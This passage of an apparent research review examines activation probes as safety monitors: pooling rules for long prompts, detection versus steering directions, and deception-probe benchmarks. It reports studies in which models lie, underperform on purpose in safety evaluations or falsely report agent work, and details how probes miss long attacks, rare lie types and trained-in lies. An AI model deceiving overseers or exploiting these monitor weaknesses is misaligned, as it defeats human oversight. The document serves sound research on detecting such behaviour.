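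With a separate threshold for each length, set so that 1% of harmless texts are false alarms, the recall in this example is:

| Tokens in the text | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 56% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10% |

A rolling window can do much better than both if the 20 signal tokens are next to each other. In a window of ten signal tokens, the mean is still 3, but the standard deviation of the noise falls to 1/√10, or 0.32, so the window's mean is 9.5 standard deviations above the noise. This is enough to detect almost every harmful text, even one with a million tokens. If the signal tokens are far apart, each window contains at most one, which raises its mean by only 0.3, and the maximum works better.

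### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares six of these rules: last token, mean, maximum, softmax, attention and a rolling window of 40 tokens. The probes had to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's actions could have serious consequences. The researchers trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, using activations from layer 31 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested them on six other datasets. GPT-4o provided the labels.

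Attention, softmax and mean pooling worked best, with only small differences between them. Using the last token gave consistently poor results. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which gives an advantage to rules that use every token. The maximum and the rolling window came close to the best results on one set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may have been enough to identify the stakes. None of the texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens, so this comparison provides little evidence about very long inputs.

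The attention probe had an average AUROC of 0.916. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation those models did, because it reuses activations the monitored model has already produced.

The probe made two kinds of mistake on handwritten prompts. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". It also gave a harmful request a lower score when they placed it after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona, which is consistent with dilution. In another example, the word "jammer" scored high, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", so it classified the text as low-stakes.

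McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They sent the language model the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the two scores. In many cases this matched the language model's performance with a half to a third of the compute. Even some language models that did worse than the probe improved the combined result, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. But scores near the median indicate uncertainty only because half the test conversations were high-stakes. In ordinary use, few conversations are high-stakes, so the median one would usually be a clear negative.

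### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Length matters much more in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe detectors for prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training them on very long prompts is expensive, so the researchers trained them on short prompts and conversations and tested how well they transferred:

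| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short benign questions about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Benign conversations about security | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long ordinary coding prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Known jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
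| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No | Yes |

The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long ordinary prompts averaged more than 900,000. To make a long attack, the researchers combined a harmful request with the code of several software projects. They varied the position of the request, putting it at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

For each type of probe, they trained 100 versions from different random starting values and kept the one that performed best on the validation data. They also used the validation data to set the threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

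Two of the new probes use MultiMax or a rolling window with attention. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network. The rolling version computes the attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest:

maxₜ [ Σ exp(q·yⱼ)·(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ) ]

where yⱼ is the network's output for token j and both sums cover the ten tokens ending at t. It uses ten such pairs of q and v. A third probe came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the two that the researchers kept both resembled MultiMax.

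The error rates were:

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
| MultiMax, 20 directions | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
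| Rolling window with attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts for every classifier except the attention probe trained on long prompts. If the set was that size, the mean probe missed 229 attacks, the attention probe 203 and the rolling probe 7. These differences are far too large to be due to chance.

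The mean probe failed as the dilution example predicts. Attention pooling can fail for the same reason, because its weights add up to one. Suppose each of 20 harmful tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Together they receive 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 2% in a prompt of a million. In this test, the attention probe missed most of the attacks and flagged none of the ordinary long prompts, although Kramár and colleagues describe its problem as flagging too many long prompts.

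The moving average and MultiMax had the opposite problem. They found nearly all the long attacks but also flagged many ordinary long prompts, as expected when taking a maximum over a million tokens. With α = 0.5, the moving average reduces noise only about as much as a plain average of three tokens, so it behaves almost like a maximum. The rolling window with attention avoided both problems, even though its training data contained no long prompts.

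Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but was 22 times as expensive. The AlphaEvolve probe is a less clear case of transfer from short prompts. Its final weights came from short data, but the search that designed it used some long prompts to score candidates.

The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks spread over a conversation and 42% of attacks rewritten by a language model. No classifier was best on every dataset. On public datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, ordinary attention pooling did as well as any of the new designs. The new designs therefore seem to help mainly when prompts in use are much longer than those in training.

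The final system combines the probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a threshold t₀, and as an attack if the score is above a second threshold t₁. Flash decides the cases in between. At the setting with the lowest error, this combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues give the share of prompts sent to Flash at this setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

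The cost saving is more certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the error bars were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers chose the setting after seeing the test results. They also write that one of their probes outperformed all the language models, but in their results table Flash has a lower weighted error (2.04% against 2.50%). The probes still came close at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

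### Keywords and longer passages

Pooling rules that emphasise a few tokens can cause a probe to misclassify technical vocabulary as harmful intent. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in conversations about biology and chemistry, where scientists and attackers use many of the same words. Its probe has to work while the model is still writing, so it can use only the tokens so far. It combines activations from all layers rather than using just one.

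The method first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at every position, giving a window score z̄ₜ. During training, the score for the whole conversation is the mean of the eight highest window scores. For harmless conversations, training also adds a penalty,

Σ pₜ(z̄ₜ − μ)² / Σ pₜ

where the weight pₜ is larger for windows with higher scores and μ is the weighted mean. The penalty is large when a few windows score far above the others, so it discourages the probe from reacting to isolated words. He and colleagues found that applying it to harmful conversations as well made detection worse, because real evidence can appear in several separate places.

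At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method increased recall by 35.55% over strong earlier probes of this kind. It also raised AUROC from a baseline of 97.4% to about 98.2%, as implied by a 31.2% reduction in the remaining error. It helped little on the high-stakes datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, where it scored up to 1.4% below the best alternative. Those texts averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 for the biology and chemistry conversations, so there was less text over which evidence could accumulate.

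Averaging the eight highest-scoring windows probably does less than He and colleagues suggest. They argue that a detection then needs support from several windows, but neighbouring windows share 15 of their 16 tokens. If one token scores 32 and all the others score 0, the 16 windows that contain it each score 2. The eight highest windows therefore all depend on that token, and their mean is also 2. Averaging over 16 tokens does reduce the spike from 32 to 2, but the penalty may do more to make the probe use information beyond single words.

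### Averaging over generated tokens

Mean pooling works well when many tokens carry different parts of the same information. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) gave Qwen3-14B captions of images and asked it to imagine each scene. They recorded the activations for the 128 tokens it generated and tested whether captions of similar images had similar activations. Their measure compares the similarities between the captions' activations with the similarities a vision model finds between the images. It is 1 if the two patterns match perfectly and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

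The mean over all generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token. Activations from the prompt scored only 0.184, and their mean was no better than the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. This is probably because each token's activation can reflect only the text up to that point, so the first tokens of a caption carry little information about the scene and dilute the mean. Generated tokens come after the whole caption, and each can add information. Averaging over layers did not improve the score.

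Averaging also reduces noise, which could have raised the score by itself, so the researchers shuffled the images so that they no longer matched the captions. The advantage of the mean disappeared. Combining three answers to the same prompt also worked better than using any one of them. But when Qwen3 processed text written by a weaker model, the score first rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. The researchers suggest that factual mistakes in the later text caused the drop.

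This experiment measured similarity between whole descriptions, so it doesn't show that mean pooling can find one harmful sentence. The best pooling rule can differ even between similar tasks. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) classifies text about companies' environmental, social and governance practices. Last-token pooling worked best for environmental content, while maximum pooling worked best for social and governance content.

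The choice of tokens also matters. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that template tokens made up 53% of their training examples for high-stakes conversations. They left out these tokens because they were the same in both classes and diluted the signal. They then compared last-token, mean and attention pooling for deception, high stakes and sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the best pooling method and layer depended on the behaviour and the data.

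## Directions for detecting and directions for steering

The best direction for detecting a property may be a poor one for steering, because a detector has to separate the signal from other variation in the activations, while a steering vector only has to add the signal. The covariance matrix describes this other variation by listing how much each entry of the activation varies and how closely each pair of entries varies together. The mean activation difference doesn't describe it, even if the difference is the same vector for every input.

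### Patterns and filters

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) draws this distinction for brain recordings. A pattern describes how strongly a signal appears in each measurement channel, such as an electrode. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts the signal from all the channels together. Surgeons need the pattern to decide where to cut, whereas the filter is the right choice for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals, because the device only has to read the signal accurately.

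Their simplest example has two channels:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The first channel records s + d and the second records only d, where s is the signal and d is a distractor, such as the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers s exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). The signal appears only in the first channel, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter gives both channels weights of equal size, although the second contains no signal.

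Haufe and colleagues convert a filter w into its pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the measurements:

pattern ∝ Cov(x) w

Suppose s is 2 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest, and d varies independently with a standard deviation of 3. The variance of s is 1 and that of d is 9, so the rows of the covariance matrix are (10, 9) and (9, 9). Multiplying this matrix by (1, −1) gives (10 − 9, 9 − 9), or (1, 0). The difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the same direction.

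Using the pattern to detect means scoring each input by x₁ alone. The two groups' means are 2 apart, but the distractor adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, so the AUROC is only 0.68. The filter removes the distractor and has an AUROC of 1.

Steering can be illustrated with an input that has no signal and a distractor of 5, so its activation is (5, 5). Adding (2, 0) along the pattern gives (7, 5), the activation of an input with the signal and the same distractor. Adding (1, −1) along the filter gives (6, 4). Both results score 2 on the filter, but (6, 4) is the activation of an input with the signal and a distractor of 4. Steering along the filter has changed the second channel, which carries no signal, and this also changes anything later layers compute from that channel.

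The filter isn't always worse for steering. If the later layers used only x₁ − x₂, adding (1, −1) would have the same effect as adding (2, 0) with a smaller change to the activation. If they used only x₁, adding (1, −1) would have half the effect of adding (2, 0). The covariance matrix doesn't show which quantity the later layers use.

A filter can even give its largest weight to a channel with no signal. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best filter is (1, 2). Adding twice the second channel cancels part of the noise in the first, which reduces the variance of the score from 1.02 to 0.42 while the means stay 3 apart, so the separation d′ rises from 3.0 to 4.6.

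*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) extended the distinction from brain imaging to neural networks and pointed out that the distractor largely determines the direction of a linear model's weights. Brain researchers still convert weights into patterns for this reason, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

### The difference of means is a pattern

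For two classes of activations, the standard filter is the Fisher discriminant,

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each class, averaged over the two classes. This is essentially the correction that Marks and Tegmark applied to their mass-mean probes. It gives less weight to directions in which inputs of the same class vary widely. As Braun notes, the discriminant points in the same direction as the difference of means if both classes have the same covariance and vary equally in every direction.

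Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show that the pattern of this filter is the difference of means. If a fraction π of the inputs have the property, the covariance of all the activations is Σ + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ. Multiplying this by the filter gives

Cov(h) w = (1 + π(1 − π) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ

The expression in brackets is a single number, so the result is a multiple of Δμ. A difference-of-means steering vector therefore adds a pattern, while a probe trained by logistic regression learns something closer to a filter.

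### Weights of 150 probes

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) measured how far apart these directions are. They studied chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the activation into a second prompt, which asked the same question but told the model to answer immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" if it didn't.

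They trained logistic-regression probes to distinguish the two kinds of activation on 25 tasks, at three layers of two models, for a total of 150 probes. The average AUROC at the main layer was 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The median cosine similarities were:

| Directions compared | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and difference of means | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe weights and pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
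| Probe weights across training runs | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Difference of means across training runs | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The figures across training runs compare the least similar pair of five runs, each of which left out a different fifth of the questions.

The similarity of 0.99 is close to what we would expect from the algebra. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) explains that a pattern depends on the weights only through the probe's predictions, so probes that make the same predictions have the same pattern, even if their weights are very different. We learn more about the models from the low similarity between weights and pattern, which were typically 73 degrees apart in Llama and 77 degrees apart in Qwen. Random error in the weights probably isn't the main reason for these large angles, because the weights were fairly similar across runs. But any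 two runs shared three quarters of their training questions, which makes the weights look more stable than they are.

Mehrafarin and Konstas steered with a separate direction for each question, computed from the recovering and failed activations in the model's reasoning on that question. Rotating the last activation of the immediate-answer prompt to this direction raised average accuracy from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. When they averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was only 46% in Llama and 50% in Qwen. They didn't steer with the probe weights, so their study doesn't test whether those steer better than the directions they used.

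This is a large loss from averaging, but it may not apply to behaviours such as honesty. The labels depend on the correct answer, so each question's direction may partly encode that answer. Directions that encode different answers would cancel when averaged.

### Between the filter and the pattern

Sadeghi and Becker tested both tasks along a continuous range of directions,

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the filter, and a large λ gives one close to the difference of means. In the example with the filter (1, 2), setting λ to 0.15 gives (1, 1) and setting it to 1 gives about (1, 0.26). Some λ is necessary in practice, because Σ has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions.

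The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on everything, so the experiments compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

The best direction for detection differed from the best one for steering in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and the best steering directions were closer to the difference of means. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two fixed directions, although directions that affect neutral sentences equally may not disturb the task equally. The study calculated its directions from Σ, and trained probes may behave differently.

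The difference of means wasn't always the best steering vector. For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27–56% larger effect in the main tests. That advantage depended on the layer, and it shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used matched texts for detection and steering.

They also steered models towards "unknown" on factual questions, to make them admit ignorance instead of giving a wrong answer. This raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, which the model repeated in at most two of five further attempts. The share rose by only 2 to 5 points on errors that the model repeated at least four times. The effect of one averaged direction therefore depended heavily on how consistently the model gave the same wrong answer.

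### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared methods for both tasks on 500 concepts, in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The methods had 144 training examples per concept. For steering, a language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the whole score 0. The averages were:

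| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference of means had the highest AUROC, but its lead over the linear probe and ReFT-r1 wasn't statistically significant. In steering, it scored more than twice as high as the linear probe, but far below ReFT-r1 and prompting. It also scored below the methods that fine-tuned the model, which ranged from 0.615 to 0.741. Choosing a sparse autoencoder feature for its detection accuracy raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 without improving steering.

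The steering scores are low in absolute terms. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, so an average of 0.239 means that at least three quarters of the responses scored 0. For the linear probe, at least 90% did.

The detection task was probably too easy to show the advantage of a filter. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, while the model under test wrote most of the negative ones, so differences in style may also have made them easier to tell apart. In addition, there were only 144 examples from which to learn the covariance.

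### When the means differ in topic

Covariance can also improve a steering vector if the two groups of examples differ in something besides the property. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested this on ten AxBench concepts, using training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The steering vector, which was the target concept's mean minus the average of all the concepts, then had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

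Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, finds directions in which examples of the target concept lie far from the overall average while examples of other concepts stay close to it. It keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies in those directions. This reduced the vector's similarity with the topic direction to 0.07 and raised the score to 0.543, without using topic labels. Explicitly removing the topic direction gave a score of 0.583.

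The method of Xenos and colleagues scored 0.84 on the full set of AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.48 for the ordinary difference of means and 1.03 for prompting. These scores aren't comparable with those of Wu and colleagues, who used a different judge and chose the steering strengths differently.

### Three behaviours in one model

Bajwa and Poesio compared detection and steering in Llama 3.1 8B for deception, high stakes and sycophancy. They combined difference of means and logistic regression with the pooling rules described earlier, which gave five probes. They then tested these on data unlike the training examples: lies in role-play and sales scenarios, real conversations with varying stakes, and replies to false claims about arithmetic. The AUROCs were:

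| Probe | Deception | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, last token | 0.696 | 0.687 | 0.879 |
| Difference of means, mean | 0.679 | 0.737 | 0.802 |
| Logistic regression, last token | 0.571 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.722 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.685 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

Logistic regression with mean pooling was the best detector of deception and high stakes, but difference of means at the last token was the best for sycophancy. The lead for deception was small, and the confidence intervals overlapped. All the probes did much better on held-out data of the same kind as the training examples than on the real conversations. For high stakes, the best recall at a 1% false-positive rate dropped from 94% to 7%.

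For steering, they added each direction at five neighbouring layers while the model read a transcript without the behaviour. They then asked the model whether the behaviour was present and compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO". A score of 0 means that steering changed nothing, and a score of 1 means that it moved the answer by the full gap between transcripts without the behaviour and transcripts with it. At a steering strength of 1, the scores were:

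| Direction | Deception (role-play) | High stakes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, mean | 0.13 | 0.72 | −0.92 |
| Logistic regression, mean | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.54 |

Difference of means steered best for deception and high stakes, and logistic regression with attention pooling steered best for sycophancy. Doubling the steering strength didn't change which direction was best for each behaviour. The difference-of-means score for sycophancy rose to 0.40, but attention pooling reached 0.77.

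Bajwa and Poesio suggest that the reversal comes partly from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies use the same template and usually differ only in the final answer. Mean pooling dilutes this difference, while attention pooling can learn to focus on the answer. Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with the last-token direction, although it was the best detector of sycophancy.

The tables support this explanation. With mean pooling, logistic regression detects all three behaviours, including sycophancy, better than difference of means does. The apparent reversal comes from comparing directions that use different pooling rules, so it doesn't show that difference of means is inherently better at detecting sycophancy or that logistic regression is better at steering it.

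The way they set the steering strength may also favour difference of means. They scaled each direction so that a strength of 1 would move the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it. Only the difference of means can do this exactly. Any other direction can only match the two averages' scores along that direction. The length of the vector that does so is the length of the difference of means multiplied by the cosine similarity between the two. At a similarity of 0.3, the vector would be less than a third as long as the difference of means, so some of the weakness of logistic regression may come from steering with a shorter vector. Sadeghi and Becker's comparison at equal side effects reduces this problem.

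Changing the model's judgement of a transcript didn't reliably change its own behaviour. Bajwa and Poesio had the model write new replies under steering, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated them from 1 to 10. In the real conversations, difference of means at a strength of 2 raised the high-stakes rating only from 1.7 to 2.4, although it moved the model's judgement by more than the full gap. For sycophancy, a strength of 1 raised the rating from 1.0 to 9.4, while the judgement score was strongly negative. Coherence fell from 8.2 to 4.2. Each rating averages only 24 replies, and the researchers didn't check the ratings against human ratings.

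## What averaging means for safety detectors

Developers usually report one overall score for a safety detector, such as its recall on a test set. That score is an average over cases, so it can be high even when the detector misses most of the cases in one group.

### Groups hidden in an overall score

Suppose a detector catches 95% of a common kind of deceptive answer and 30% of a rare kind. If the common kind makes up 90% of the deceptive answers in a test set and the rare kind makes up the other 10%, overall recall is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 30%, or 88.5%. A detector that caught 88.5% of each kind would have the same recall.

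A detector built from a difference of means tends to miss rare kinds of deception, because each kind contributes to the difference in proportion to its share of the training examples. Suppose one kind makes up 90% of the deceptive examples and another makes up 10%, and their activation differences have equal length and are at right angles. The averaged direction then has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the common kind and 0.11 with the rare kind. If each difference is four times as long as the standard deviation of the noise, and the threshold flags 1% of honest answers, the detector catches 95% of the common kind and 3% of the rare kind.

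Giving the two kinds equal weight in training would raise recall on the rare kind from 3% to 69%, but lower it on the common kind from 95% to 69%. Overall recall on the test set would fall from 86% to 69%. A developer who chose between the two detectors by overall recall would pick the one that misses nearly all of the rare kind, even if that kind did more damage.

The deception results from Bajwa and Poesio combine two test sets in this way. Logistic regression with mean pooling had an AUROC above 0.95 on the set of 54 examples and 0.71 on the set of 742. Its overall AUROC of 0.72 mostly reflects the larger set. In the smaller set, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive replies are identical and only the system prompt makes one of them deceptive. In the larger set, the replies themselves differ.

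### AUROC and false alarms

AUROC is also an average, of recall over every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. A monitor that reads many conversations has to operate near the bottom of that range. If 1,000 out of a million conversations are deceptive, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 10,000 false alarms, ten times the number of real cases. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the average, so a detector could miss every deceptive conversation at those rates and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

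The probes in *AgentDecept* (2026) came fairly close to this extreme. The benchmark gives AI agents tasks such as clearing an inbox, and adds pressure such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. Some agents then report work they haven't done. To detect this, the researchers replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied linear probes to its activations. The probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979, but its recall was 19% at a false-positive rate of 1%, 57% at 2% and 100% at 5%. These figures are rough because there were only 37 falsified transcripts.

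These figures also make detection look more accurate than it is, because recall is measured per transcript and the false-positive rate per turn. If one flagged turn is enough to flag a transcript, and false alarms are independent between turns, a false-positive rate of 1% per turn would flag 18% of honest 20-turn transcripts.

### The probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues

Much of the work on deception probes builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), by Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, describes the training data. The researchers insert each simple factual statement as the model's reply twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.

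The training data leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so they include "The blue whale is the" but not the next word, "largest" or "smallest". The probe is a logistic regression that learns to distinguish the two instructions using activations on identical words. On new data, it scores every token of a response and averages the scores.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probes on Llama 3.3 70B in situations where the model deceived someone for a reason, such as concealing insider trading, deliberately underperforming in a safety evaluation, or playing a character with a motive to lie. The probes had an AUROC above 0.96 on several of these test sets, and the researchers reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

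In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce that recall only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method was supposed to average the token scores within each ordinary answer, then set the threshold so that 1% of those averages exceeded it. The code instead set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers. Correcting this lowered recall on the role-playing set from 96% to 73.2%.

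Since the correction lowered recall, it must have raised the threshold, so the original threshold flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. This may be because pooling tokens gives long answers more weight than short ones, so a few short answers with high scores would hardly affect the threshold.

These probes also flag honest text. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe trained the same way on Gemma 2 9B reacted to harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive when the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

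### Results by kind of lie

Natarajan and colleagues tested this kind of probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. They also trained probes with instructions for 16 specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, and picked the best of them for each set. The AUROCs for half of the sets, with the average over all ten, were:

| Test set | Standard probe | Best targeted probe |
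|---|---|---|
| Persuading the user of a falsehood about the model | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Underperforming on purpose | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Contradicting known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Picking the best of many probes after seeing the results exaggerates the gains, because a probe can come out best partly by chance. Natarajan and colleagues therefore also picked the best probe on half of each set and tested it on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first on the second half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so part of the gain is real.

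Probes trained on examples from the test sets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations contain enough information to separate honest from deceptive answers within almost every set, although some of that information may be specific to how the researchers built the set. The standard probe fails because it uses one direction for every set.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested several types of probe on four sets from Liars' Bench, a collection of different kinds of lies. For the difference of means at an early layer of Mistral Small 3.1, with a default threshold, the results were:

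| Kind of lie | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about the model itself, on instruction | 0.62 | 97% |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.44 | 5% |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics | 0.62 | 0% |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 1% |

Two of the sets have the same AUROC, but recall is 97% on one and 0% on the other. AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks answers within a set. If all the scores in a set are higher or lower than in the training data, a fixed threshold flags nearly everything or nearly nothing. On the set with 97% recall, an AUROC of only 0.62 implies that the probe also flagged more than a third of the honest answers.

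An AUROC of 0.14 means the probe usually scored honest answers higher than deceptive ones. Reversing its sign would improve detection on that set but ruin it elsewhere.

The results for the multiple-choice questions are less certain because of labelling errors. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers in the Llama 3.3 70B version of that set, and it disagreed with the labels on 34% of the answers labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

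Lies that a model learns in training are also harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as their belief about the user's gender, and kept only answers that contradicted a belief stated in the model's written reasoning. For the probe modelled on Goldowsky-Dill's, median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies it caught and the share of honest answers it passed) fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on these models, barely above chance. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so a badly placed threshold probably explains some of the drop in balanced accuracy.

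This can also happen without training. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed an ordinary model to hide the user's gender, the same probe's balanced accuracy was still about 0.5.

Models can also lie without being trained or told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on instructed deception separated honest from deceptive answers with a balanced accuracy of 0.89. But a probe that also had to identify the kind of deception recognised only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest answers. If 90% of answers were honest and the rest were split equally between fabrications and omissions, this second probe would still have an overall accuracy of 92%.

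Recall was even lower in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), where a lie detector at its working threshold flagged 9% of spontaneous lies in an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% in a 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers describe the missed lies as subtle.

### What the probe learns from its training pairs

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated why such probes fail. They used system prompts like "You are a staunch flat-earther" to make three models give false answers to factual questions. In Llama 3.3 70B, a Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the false answers followed these prompts and the true answers followed an ordinary one. When both kinds of answer followed the same flat-earther or similar prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. The probe had mostly detected the difference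 between the prompts.

The training pairs make this mistake likely, because the contrast between the two instructions survives averaging, as in Braun's experiments with instruction prompts.

In another test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. The same probe's AUROC was 0.170, which suggests that it tracked whether an answer followed instructions more than whether it was true. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a simple linear probe on data that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so that obedience and truth no longer went together. This probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on the persona data with shared prompts, so the main weakness was the training data, and a single direction could still work well.

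How serious these failures are depends on the definition of a lie. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. Cooney and colleagues caution that a model playing a role may sincerely adopt the role's beliefs. If so, a probe that classifies a model's answers as honest while it plays a flat-earther might be right.

### Training on many kinds of falsehood

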